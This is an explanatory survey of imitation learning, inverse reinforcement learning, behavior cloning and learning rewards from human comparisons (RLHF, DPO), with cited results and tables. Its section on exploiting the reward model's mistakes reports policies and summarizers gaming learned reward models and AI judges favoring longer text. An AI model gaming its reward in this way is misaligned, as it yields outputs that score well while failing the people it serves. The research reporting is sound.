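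In a test with 100 small mazes, a version that skipped the opening round did as well with 20 demonstrations as an algorithm that took the mazes in turn did with 100. This version often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that no ordinary square was worth more than another.

Villin and colleagues prove that, in every available environment, the loss from using the learned reward shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. In other environments, there may be an additional loss that more demonstrations can't reduce, because it comes from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals.

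They also gave IRL and imitation 100 demonstrations in small random environments with 20 states, then compared the two methods on 1,000 new sets of dynamics. The scores are the worst shortfall against the expert, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. In one condition, the ten training environments all differed from one another to a similar degree. In the other, some were much more alike than others.

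| Method | Training environments used | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active IRL, no opening round | Chosen from ten | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL | Ten in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| RIME, a robust imitation method | Several | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behavior cloning | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL | One | 26.62 | 96.06 |

With demonstrations from one environment, behavior cloning beat IRL in both conditions. IRL could replan for new dynamics and cloning could not, so planning well for the wrong reward was worse than continuing the old behavior. With demonstrations from several environments, IRL did better than cloning, but where the differences were similar, RIME got most of the same improvement without learning a transferable reward. In that case, variety in the demonstrations seems to have mattered more than whether a method learned a reward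 or a policy. Where the differences were uneven, active IRL clearly beat every form of imitation.

In these experiments, every combination of state and action had its own free reward, so IRL had no help from reward features. A short list of features can prevent much of the ambiguity. For example, a reward based only on minutes and turns across traffic can't include a bonus for arriving at a particular junction, so it leaves almost no room for shaping. Designers who use neural networks no longer have to choose features, but they lose this protection. Villin and colleagues also assume that the expert follows the maximum-entropy model with a known amount of randomness. People who deviate from the model in other ways add more ambiguity.

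A learned reward can therefore be relied on to transfer only with extra information, either from demonstrations under varied dynamics or from well-founded restrictions on the reward. Many roboticists were learning rewards with a flexible network in a single environment, where transfer is not guaranteed. Those who could collect demonstrations under many different conditions could instead train a policy on all of them.

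## Why did copying actions work better than theory predicted?

Researchers have long cited compounding error as a reason to prefer methods that let the learner practice, such as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), over behavior cloning. A cloned policy that makes a small mistake may reach a situation missing from its training data, make a worse mistake there, and move further and further from anything the expert did. In practice, this problem was often far milder than the worst case, and simple changes to cloning reduced it further. It still matters in rare and dangerous situations, and the clearest evidence for that comes from driving.

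### How one mistake leads to another

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and a cloned policy picks the wrong action in 1% of the situations the expert meets. If each mistake affected only its own step, the policy would make one mistake per attempt on average. If the first mistake instead led to unfamiliar situations where the policy got every later step wrong, the average would be about 37.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general limit. Let ε be the policy's error rate in the expert's situations and T the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then the policy's expected total cost C satisfies

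$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi_E) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The square arises because there are T chances to make the first mistake, and each can spoil up to T steps. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound allows an extra cost of 100, which guarantees nothing because a policy that fails at every step has a total cost of only 100. Researchers have constructed problems in which the cost grows with T², so the bound can't be improved without further assumptions.

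The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), brings the expert back during training:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and return to step 2.

If the final policy has error rate ε in the situations it reaches on its own, the extra loss is at most uTε, where u is the most loss a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small. With u = 1, the bound in the example falls from 100 to 1. When one wrong action ruins the whole attempt, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

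Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game where the kart can fall off a track floating in space. A linear controller steered the kart using images of 25 by 19 pixels. When the controller was trained by cloning, the kart kept falling off however many human laps the researchers added, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. DAgger added about one lap of data per round, and the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so the recordings never showed what to do right next to an obstacle.

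DAgger needs an expert available throughout training, which can be expensive or impossible, whereas IRL needs only the original recordings and an environment to practice in. Swamy proves in his thesis that such practice can prevent compounding error under certain conditions, while no method that learns only from fixed recordings can rule it out in general. This is a strong theoretical argument for IRL over cloning.

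### Long tasks without extra mistakes

Cloning did better than this in practice partly because more data lowers the error rate. If the error rate ε is 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the policy that never recovers from a mistake makes about half a mistake per attempt instead of 37. In one set of Swamy's own tests, cloning solved every task with 25 demonstrations and 100,000 steps of gradient descent. Other methods did better with less data. In a further test, cloning alone nearly matched the expert, and DAgger performed about the same.

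Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the length of a task matters less than the older theory suggested. They analyzed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is already the usual choice in practice. Given n recorded trajectories, it trains the policy to minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{1}{\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}$$

A step adds 0.11 to the loss if the policy gave the expert's action a probability of 90%, and 4.6 if it gave the action a probability of 1%.

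For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved that the cloned policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the expert's expected total reward J by at most

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. R is the range of possible total rewards, and |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from. The length of the task doesn't appear. With 1,000 possible policies, 1,000 recordings and δ at 5%, the shortfall is at most 8.5% of the reward range, whether the task takes ten steps or ten thousand. The older analysis multiplies by T, which gives about 99% of the range at 100 steps, ignoring a constant factor.

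The proof compares whole trajectories instead of single steps. The learner and the expert are in the same states until the learner first departs from the expert, so the expert's recordings are good evidence of how often the learner will depart. The older estimate was the error rate per step multiplied by T, as if a few mistakes were spread over every attempt. But such mistakes would conflict with nearly every long recording, so training can remove them. The mistakes that remain are mostly concentrated in a few unusual attempts, and multiplying by T counts the same failed attempt many times.

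The result assumes that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical systems do, and that one of the available policies matches the expert exactly. It also assumes that the total reward stays within a fixed range as the task gets longer. If the reward grows with the number of steps, the shortfall grows in proportion to T, which is still better than T². Learning is slower when the expert acts inconsistently. Under the same conditions, Foster and colleagues also proved that no method that consults the expert during training, including DAgger, can do better on every problem, though they constructed special cases in which DAgger needs far fewer demonstrations.

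The exact-match requirement helps reconcile this with the racing game. A linear function of a few hundred pixels probably can't reproduce a person's steering, so more laps could not have fixed the controller. Large neural networks come much closer to an exact match, which may partly explain why cloning improved so much in the 2010s.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by making tasks longer while keeping the range of rewards fixed. On a simulated two-legged walker, the shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task, and on the Atari game Beamrider it shrank slightly. The shortfall did grow when the task was to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences require a more complex policy. In all these tests, the expert was a neural network and the learner had the same architecture, so an exact match was possible, which isn't guaranteed when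 the expert is human.

### Why robots predict many actions at once

A robot's motor command never exactly matches the expert's, so its trajectory departs from the expert's almost at once. How well copying works then depends on whether these small differences fade or grow. An error of one millimeter that doubles at every step exceeds a kilometer after 20 steps.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this case. Errors can grow exponentially even if the robot is stable on its own and the expert controls it well. A learned policy may respond slightly wrongly to a deviation, which makes the deviation larger, and then respond wrongly to the larger deviation at the next step.

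A policy can interrupt this compounding of errors by predicting a chunk of several actions and carrying them out without observing the new state in between. If the robot is stable, disturbances shrink during the chunk. Many robots are stable because a fast low-level controller already pulls the arm toward the position the policy outputs.

Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that, for robots that are not stable by themselves, no learning algorithm can avoid exponentially growing errors in the worst case if it uses only ordinary expert recordings. Adding random noise to some of the expert's actions during recording is enough to solve this, because the data then show how the expert corrects small deviations. The expert must be able to recover from these deviations, but isn't needed again once training begins. With enough noise, this method worked as well on a simulated running robot as more elaborate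 methods that consult the expert repeatedly, and on a simulated humanoid it sometimes worked better.

Chunks are now standard in robot learning, but the reasons they help are still under debate. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compared several ways of using a cloned policy on simulated robot-arm tasks from two benchmarks, Libero and Robomimic. Each Libero task comes with 50 successful human demonstrations. The table shows success rates:

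| Tasks | One action at a time | Chunks | Single actions, fixed delay | Single actions, random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Libero-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% |

The delayed policies choose a new action at every step, but base it on what the robot observed several steps earlier. The older observation helps partly because people pause during demonstrations. When demonstrators opened a drawer, they stopped for several steps after reaching the handle. Nothing in the image changes during the pause, so a policy can't tell from the current image alone when to start pulling, but it can from an image taken before the pause. Across the Libero-90 demonstrations, the person's action was easiest to predict from the observation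 ten steps earlier.

An older observation also reflects fewer of the robot's recent errors. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, for smooth and predictable dynamics, a chunk or delay of k steps reduces the worst-case growth of errors over T steps from a factor of about $2^T$ to about $(k+1)^{T/k}$. For 100 steps and a k of 20, the factor falls from about 10³⁰ to about 4 million, which is still too large to be a useful guarantee. But when each command is the position the robot should move to, the worst case grows only with T², and a chunk or delay divides it by k.

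These results count against the popular explanation that chunks help because the policy makes fewer decisions. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one, yet it beat chunks on Libero-90. On Robomimic, a fixed delay did worse than chunks, but choosing the delay at random at each step closed most of the gap. This is probably because a policy trained on chunks has learned to predict each action from observations of many different ages, and using all these predictions works somewhat like averaging several models.

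### Several good actions

Another common explanation for cloning's success is that newer policies can represent more than one good action for the same situation. If half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network trained to minimize squared error learns the average and steers into the obstacle. A diffusion policy starts with random noise and removes some of it at each of several steps until it has an action. It can go left or right, depending on the starting noise.

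*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, names action chunks and the ability to represent several possible actions as the two critical ingredients in the success of cloned robot policies. But *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) tested the second of these on common cloning benchmarks and found that diffusion policies did better because they compute the action in several steps, with training at each intermediate step and a suitable amount of noise, not because they can represent several actions. A simple policy with only two such steps, trained by ordinary regression, performed about as well.

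Lazzati and colleagues also saw little sign that their diffusion policies chose between distinct alternatives. Benchmarks may contain few situations where demonstrators split into groups, so this ability could matter more in messier data. Still, much of the improvement seems to have come from better regression, where IRL has no special advantage.

### Text as imitation

Language models are the largest application of behavior cloning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the dynamics add that token to the text. Foster and colleagues point out that training a model to predict the next token in human writing is behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss.

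In theory, text generation should suffer from compounding error. During training, the model predicts each token from text that a person wrote, but when it generates text, it continues its own. Ross and colleagues cite an artificial example from 2006 in which a model that predicts each symbol from the one before has an error rate of 1% in training. When it relies on its own predictions for 100 symbols, it gets about 29 wrong.

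The handwriting experiment in the DAgger paper suggested that compounding errors might be a smaller problem in practice. A program read words letter by letter, using each guess to help with the next letter. It got 82% of letters right when it ignored the previous letter, 83.6% when it trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger. The previous guess was only a small part of the input, so a wrong one did limited damage. When a model generates text, however, its own output can make up nearly all of the input.

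Researchers therefore tried to train text generators against a classifier, as in adversarial imitation. Several groups reported that this produced better sentences than ordinary training. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2018) argued that these comparisons focused on quality and neglected variety. A model that always produces the same good sentence would score well if judged only on quality.

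They compared the methods at many settings of the temperature, a number that controls how strongly a model favors its likeliest words. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities before rescaling them, so probabilities of 73% and 27% become 88% and 12%. Lower temperatures give better sentences but less variety. Across the temperatures tested, models trained only to predict the next word combined quality and variety better than the adversarial models did. Compounding error appeared to do less damage than unstable adversarial training.

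This comparison was with the adversarial methods of the time, on fairly small models, so it doesn't show that imitation alone is enough to train a language model. Swamy observes that even training on an Internet's worth of text did not make language models as capable and reliable as people wanted.

### From next words to next movements

In 2021, Lili Chen and colleagues applied the same approach to control with the Decision Transformer. They arranged recorded experience as a sequence of states, actions and the total reward still to come, and trained a transformer to predict the next action. A user gets good behavior by specifying a high total reward. The method goes beyond plain imitation because the recordings must include rewards, but its results showed that a network built for text could also learn to play games and control simulated robots.

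Vision-language-action models don't need those rewards. They are usually trained to maximize the log-probability of the demonstrated action chunk, given the camera images and the instruction (Tan, Shailesh and colleagues, 2026, *RL²-VLA*). This is again cloning with the logarithmic loss. Most of these models start from a network already trained on images and text from the web, so they don't have to learn from robot data alone what a cup or a drawer looks like.

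Xu and colleagues report that the largest of these models learn from tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations. The one they use, π0.6, takes images from up to four cameras and predicts 50 actions at a time, enough for one second of movement. The robot typically carries out the first 20 or so before the model predicts again from new images. Collecting so many demonstrations is expensive, but it doesn't require a simulator, a reward or a model of the robot's dynamics. The same data can also teach many tasks at once.

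These models are much less reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Tan and colleagues cite two tests in which success rates fell, from 70.2% to 36.0% in new surroundings and from 38.2% to 14.2% with new instructions. Demonstrations also limit precision. Xu and colleagues note that small errors at critical moments can still compound into failure, and that demonstrations of delicate tasks are often noisy or inconsistent. On one difficult screw-installation task, a few hours of practice with a learned value function and a person's judgment of each attempt raised the success rate from 20% to 65%.

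### What 100,000 miles of driving left out

Driving is a hard test for cloning because the most important situations are rare. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues, mostly at the self-driving car company Waymo, had over 100,000 miles of driving recorded in San Francisco. They trained another model to predict which scenes would lead to a collision or near miss when one of Waymo's planners drove through them in simulation, so they could test each method separately on the most difficult scenes.

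Their own method, BC-SAC, combines cloning with reinforcement learning. In simplified form, it maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{data}}\left[\log\pi(a|s)\right]$$

where λ sets the weight of imitation. The reward R is hand-written and very simple. It is zero unless the car comes within one meter of another vehicle or of the road's edge, and then becomes more negative as the car gets closer. It includes nothing about comfort, manners or traffic lights, because the policy can learn those from the recordings. In unfamiliar situations, where the recordings offer little guidance, the reward has more influence.

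The results below are for policies trained on the hardest tenth of the scenes. A failure means the policy collides or leaves the road, and progress is how far it travels along the route compared with the human driver.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
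| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, BC-SAC had 55% fewer failures than plain cloning and 38% fewer than adversarial imitation, the figure that Lu and colleagues emphasize. Across all scenes, adversarial imitation had slightly fewer failures than BC-SAC, though the difference is within the variation between training runs. BC-SAC also covered less of the route, which gave it fewer chances to hit something. Adding a small reward for progress got the car considerably further with little loss of safety.

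The comparison may understate how safe BC-SAC is, because other vehicles in the simulator repeated their recorded movements and didn't react to the car. If the car slowed down more than the human driver had, traffic that would have braked in real life could hit it from behind. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of BC-SAC and 40 of adversarial imitation. In 15 of the BC-SAC failures and 6 of the adversarial imitation failures, another road user ran into the car because the car had departed from the recording.

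The choice of training data also made a large difference. A cloned policy trained on all the data failed in 9.74% of the hardest scenes. Training only on the most difficult tenth cut this to 5.79%, a reduction of about 40% without using a reward. Training only on the most difficult 1% raised the failure rate to 7.66%, probably because so few examples remained. BC-SAC was less affected by the smaller dataset because the reward made up for some of the missing demonstrations.

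Lu and colleagues' results support the old concern about compounding error. Adversarial imitation, which trains the policy on the results of its own actions, did better than cloning throughout. But the method that did best on the hardest scenes used a reward that engineers could write in two lines. The policy had learned the hard-to-specify parts of good driving through imitation, and those parts were the reason for inferring a reward.

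Later work removes even the hand-written safety reward. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to drive in simulation and rewarded it at each step for staying close to the human driver's recorded position and speed. Unlike a cloned policy, this network learns from the situations its own driving leads to, so it can learn how to return to the recorded path after a mistake.

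They trained the same network in four ways and tested it on nuPlan, a benchmark based on real driving, with scores out of 100:

| Training method | Other cars replay recordings | Other cars react |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 53.6 | 32.4 |
| Adversarial IRL | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| Cloning plus reinforcement learning, as at Waymo | 77.2 | 78.1 |
| Reward for staying close to the expert | 90.4 | 86.5 |

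Cloning did worst when other cars reacted, as they do on real roads. Adversarial IRL did much better there, but it was unstable at this scale even after Canevaro and colleagues added techniques to stabilize the classifier. In a simpler highway simulator, adversarial IRL performed about as well as their method but needed three times as many training steps.

Cloning scored low partly because the network was simple. Flow Planner, the best earlier imitation planner, has a more elaborate design and reached 83.3 with reacting traffic, without practicing in a simulator. The gap between good cloning and practice on this test was therefore about three points. The recorded path is a sensible target only while the surrounding traffic still matches the recording, so each practice attempt ended when the car hit something, left the road or strayed too far from the human's route.

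## Why did comparisons replace demonstrations as the source of rewards?

A cloned policy is rarely much better than the people it copies, and there are some tasks that nobody can demonstrate. Comparisons get around both limits, because a person who can't do a task can often still tell which of two attempts is better. Learning a reward from comparisons also takes much less computation than inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because it requires no planning. The biggest shift came in language models, although comparisons there mostly supplement demonstrations, and automatic checks now supply part of the reward.

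### A choice between two drives

In the maximum-entropy model, Z sums exp(total reward) over every drive the commuter could take. If the commuter only has to choose between two recorded drives, A and B, that sum has two terms:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{\exp r(A)}{\exp r(A) + \exp r(B)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(r(B) - r(A))}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As with the ring road and the High Street, a reward gap of one point gives the higher-reward drive a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of two points gives it an 88% chance.

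In IRL, the options are all the drives that the road map allows, so the algorithm has to know the map and plan on it to compute Z. In a comparison, both options are on the screen. The algorithm scores each one and adjusts the reward to minimize −log P for the drive the person preferred. If the current reward gives the ring road −4 and the High Street −5, choosing the ring road adds 0.31 to the loss, and choosing the High Street adds 1.31. This is ordinary classification and doesn't involve the dynamics. Planning or reinforcement learning comes afterwards, to find behavior that scores well.

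Each comparison provides at most one bit of information, while a demonstration rules out many alternatives at once. Learning from comparisons is practical only because people can make them quickly.

### Seven hundred answers

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that a few hours of answers could train a neural network to compute a useful reward. Their system ran three processes at the same time:

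1. A policy acts in a simulator, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more of the predicted reward.
2. The program picks pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, calls them equal, or says they can't be compared.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the answers so far.

The program trained several reward models and had people compare the pairs on which the models disagreed most. It also assumed that 10% of answers were random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

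To test the method, the researchers hid the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and used it only to score the finished agents. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and typically took three to five seconds per comparison. With 700 comparisons, agents on the robot tasks nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 5,500, agents learned substantially in most Atari games, but the Q\*bert agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

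Tucker and colleagues' IRL agents never learned to avoid other cars in the racing game Enduro. In the same game, the contractors favored any progress toward passing a car, and the agent trained from their answers beat one trained on the game's own score with a similar algorithm. Each result with human answers comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

The researchers also taught behaviors for which no reward existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 answers given in less than an hour. A person would struggle to demonstrate a backflip by controlling the robot's joints, but can easily see whether the robot has done one. For Atari, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, close to the $25 they spent on computing.

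### Learning from poor demonstrations

The backflip had no demonstrations, so it could not show whether a learned reward can lead to better performance than the demonstrations it was learned from. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* tests this directly. Daniel Brown and colleagues took 12 demonstrations of each of eight Atari games from partly trained agents and ranked them by their true scores. Their method, T-REX, trains a reward network on pairs of short excerpts to give higher total rewards to excerpts from better demonstrations. An agent then trains with the finished reward for 50 million frames.

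The comparison methods were the adversarial method GAIL and a form of behavior cloning that guesses the demonstrator's actions from the images:

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 |
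| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. GAIL never did, although it received the demonstrator's actions and ten demonstrations from the agent that produced the best one. GAIL tries to match its demonstrations, so even perfect imitation would only have tied with the best demonstration.

The T-REX scores are the best of three training runs, and the demonstrators were weak enough to leave plenty of room for improvement. The learned reward also explains little of the Q\*bert result, since it predicted scores poorly in that game. The agent learned to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, a repeatable trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

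Results on simulated robots were mixed. Half-Cheetah ran a distance of 143, compared with 90 for its best demonstration and 199 for an agent trained on the true reward. A four-legged robot covered only 7, while its best demonstration covered 55.

True scores are also often unavailable for ranking demonstrations. When crowd workers ranked the same Atari demonstrations instead, their majority answers were right for 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. With these rankings, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, but it scored almost nothing in Enduro, where the workers' answers were least accurate. With demonstrations from novice human players, ranked by true score, it beat the best player in three of five games. It failed in Montezuma's Revenge and Ms. Pac-Man, where a player has to navigate a maze while balancing several goals.

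### Better summaries than people wrote

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) ran a similar test on language. Reddit users often add a short summary to a long post, and these summaries served as the demonstrations. The researchers collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries, trained a reward model on those comparisons, and trained a language model using the reward model's scores as the reward.

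In 61% of comparisons, labelers preferred the summaries of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those the Reddit users had written. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the users, the figure was 43%. A preference-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters did better still. Its summaries were longer, which gave it an advantage, but labelers preferred them about 65% of the time even after a correction for length.

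Stiennon and colleagues point out that imitation doesn't distinguish a made-up fact from an unusual word choice, and that it teaches a model to reproduce bad summaries along with good ones. Comparisons can correct both problems. In their study, however, ordinary users wrote the demonstrations casually, and the labelers who judged the model's summaries came from the same team whose preferences it had learned.

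These experiments largely settle whether a learned reward can lead to better behavior than the demonstrator's. A reward learned from comparisons can, if the demonstrations leave room for improvement and the judges can recognize it. Ordinary IRL can do so only by removing occasional slips, such as the commuter's trips down the High Street, which it treats as noise around a sensible preference. But if the commuter takes the High Street every morning out of habit, IRL infers a preference for it. The same person might choose the ring road when asked to compare recordings of the two trips.

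### From demonstrations to assistants

OpenAI then used comparisons to turn its language model GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT. The procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), still began with demonstrations. As described by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, it had three stages:

1. Train GPT-3 by behavior cloning on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, written by a team of some 40 contractors.
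2. For 33,000 prompts, have contractors rank between four and nine of the models' answers, and fit a reward model to the rankings. Ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons.
3. Train the cloned model against the reward model with the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO.

For a prompt x and an answer y, the last stage maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

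where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the cloned model. The second term is a penalty for moving away from it. If training makes an answer 100 times as likely as before, the logarithm is 4.6, and β sets how many points of reward that costs.

Labelers liked plain GPT-3 least, GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt more, the cloned model more still, and InstructGPT, the preference-trained model, most. They preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT to the cloned model about 73% of the time.

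InstructGPT is good evidence that comparisons add something once a model has learned what demonstrations can teach it. It doesn't show that comparisons teach more than demonstrations, because the model that did best had learned from both. A fair test would also have included a model trained only by cloning, with the contractors' ranking time spent on writing more demonstrations.

### Dropping the reward model

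The PPO stage involves several large networks and requires the model to generate new answers throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip it. For any reward r, the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective is

$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

This is the maximum-entropy formula again, now weighted by the reference model. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too many to calculate. Solving for the reward gives

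$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the other,

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}\right)}$$

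Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model itself until this formula predicts people's answers. Suppose β is 1 and the reference policy takes each of the commuter's two routes half the time. If the trained policy takes the ring road 73% of the time, the implied reward gap is log(0.73/0.5) − log(0.27/0.5), or about one point. The formula then predicts that the commuter prefers the ring road 73% of the time. The logarithm of a cloned policy can serve as a reward for much the same reason.

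On Reddit summaries, the language model GPT-4 rated DPO's output above the human-written summaries 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. In a direct comparison, people chose DPO over PPO 58% of the time. The largest model had only 6 billion parameters, however, and PPO may have been a weak competitor. On dialogue, the researchers couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to beat Pythia-2.8B, a language model with no preference training. The results suggest that DPO was simpler than PPO and no worse at this scale. They are weaker evidence that DPO was superior, and later work found conditions in which training through a separate reward model does better.

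### Judges and checks in 2026

Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two others. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check an answer, for instance against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, a second language model can mark an answer against a list of explicit criteria (a rubric), and a program combines the marks into a single reward. Language models can also provide comparisons. By 2022, Anthropic was training models on preferences that a language model had generated by following written principles.

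When success is easy to define and can be checked reliably, engineers can again specify the reward themselves instead of collecting demonstrations or comparisons. They still have to decide how much correctness should count relative to style or length. Rubrics cover more tasks than automatic checks, but a rubric-based reward is only as good as the model that grades the answers.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

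Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change how the answers compare. Rafailov and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the best policy under the RLHF objective either, so not knowing the absolute scores is harmless for a model that gives one answer per prompt. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

The ambiguity matters more when behavior unfolds over many steps. Comparisons between equally long clips can't reveal a constant added to the reward at every step, but that constant can lead an agent to prolong a task or end it early. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing early endings from their environments, though they did so to keep the endings from giving hints about the task.

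Comparisons can also rule out some rewards that demonstrations can't. For the agent that reaches its goal from A by way of B, rewards of 0 and 1 for its two moves explain the expert's behavior exactly as well as shaped rewards of 4.5 and −4. But a person who compares clips of the two moves and judges by the original reward will prefer the second move 73% of the time, while someone judging by the shaped reward would almost always prefer the first. A few answers would therefore be enough to reject the shaped reward.

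In practice, people may prefer a clip because of what usually comes next, which brings back some of the shaping. Learned rewards can include shaping even without human judges. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on a reward learned from 1,400 comparisons, answered automatically using the true reward. These agents did slightly better on the robot tasks than agents trained on the true reward. The researchers suspected that the learned reward was also higher for behavior that typically leads to success. Such a reward speeds up learning in the original environment but may favor the wrong behavior if the dynamics change.

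### Exploiting the reward model's mistakes

A reward model is most reliable on behavior similar to its training data, but training a policy against it favors whatever scores highest, including behavior the model overrates. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same volley over and over. T-REX, which also leaves its reward model unchanged while the policy trains, favored long games of Pong with no clear winner.

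The same thing happens with text. Stiennon and colleagues optimized summarizers more and more strongly against one reward model. The summaries improved at first, then got worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. AI judges also have weaknesses that a policy could exploit. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4, given a simple prompt, chose longer and more repetitive summaries more often than people did. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues left open whether it has a similar problem.

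IRL corrects some errors in its reward during training. If the learner starts to collect more of a reward feature than the expert does, the next update lowers the reward for that feature. Repeating this loop takes a lot of computation, but methods that fit the reward only once lose this correction.

Practitioners restore part of it by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes, as Christiano and colleagues did. The penalty in the RLHF objective also helps by keeping the policy close to answers that the reward model can judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards. This is more plausible for random errors, which tend to average out, than for consistent errors, which the policy can learn to exploit.

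### When preferences go in circles

The Bradley-Terry model assigns each option one score, so if A beats B and B beats C, A must also beat C. A group of people can violate this even when every member is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

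*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a cycle like this to show that RLHF's result can depend on which pairs the raters saw. If raters compare only A with B and B with C, the fitted reward puts A two steps above C and predicts that 80% of raters prefer A to C, when only 33% do. If raters compare every pair equally often, all three answers get the same score, and a small error can decide which one the model always gives.

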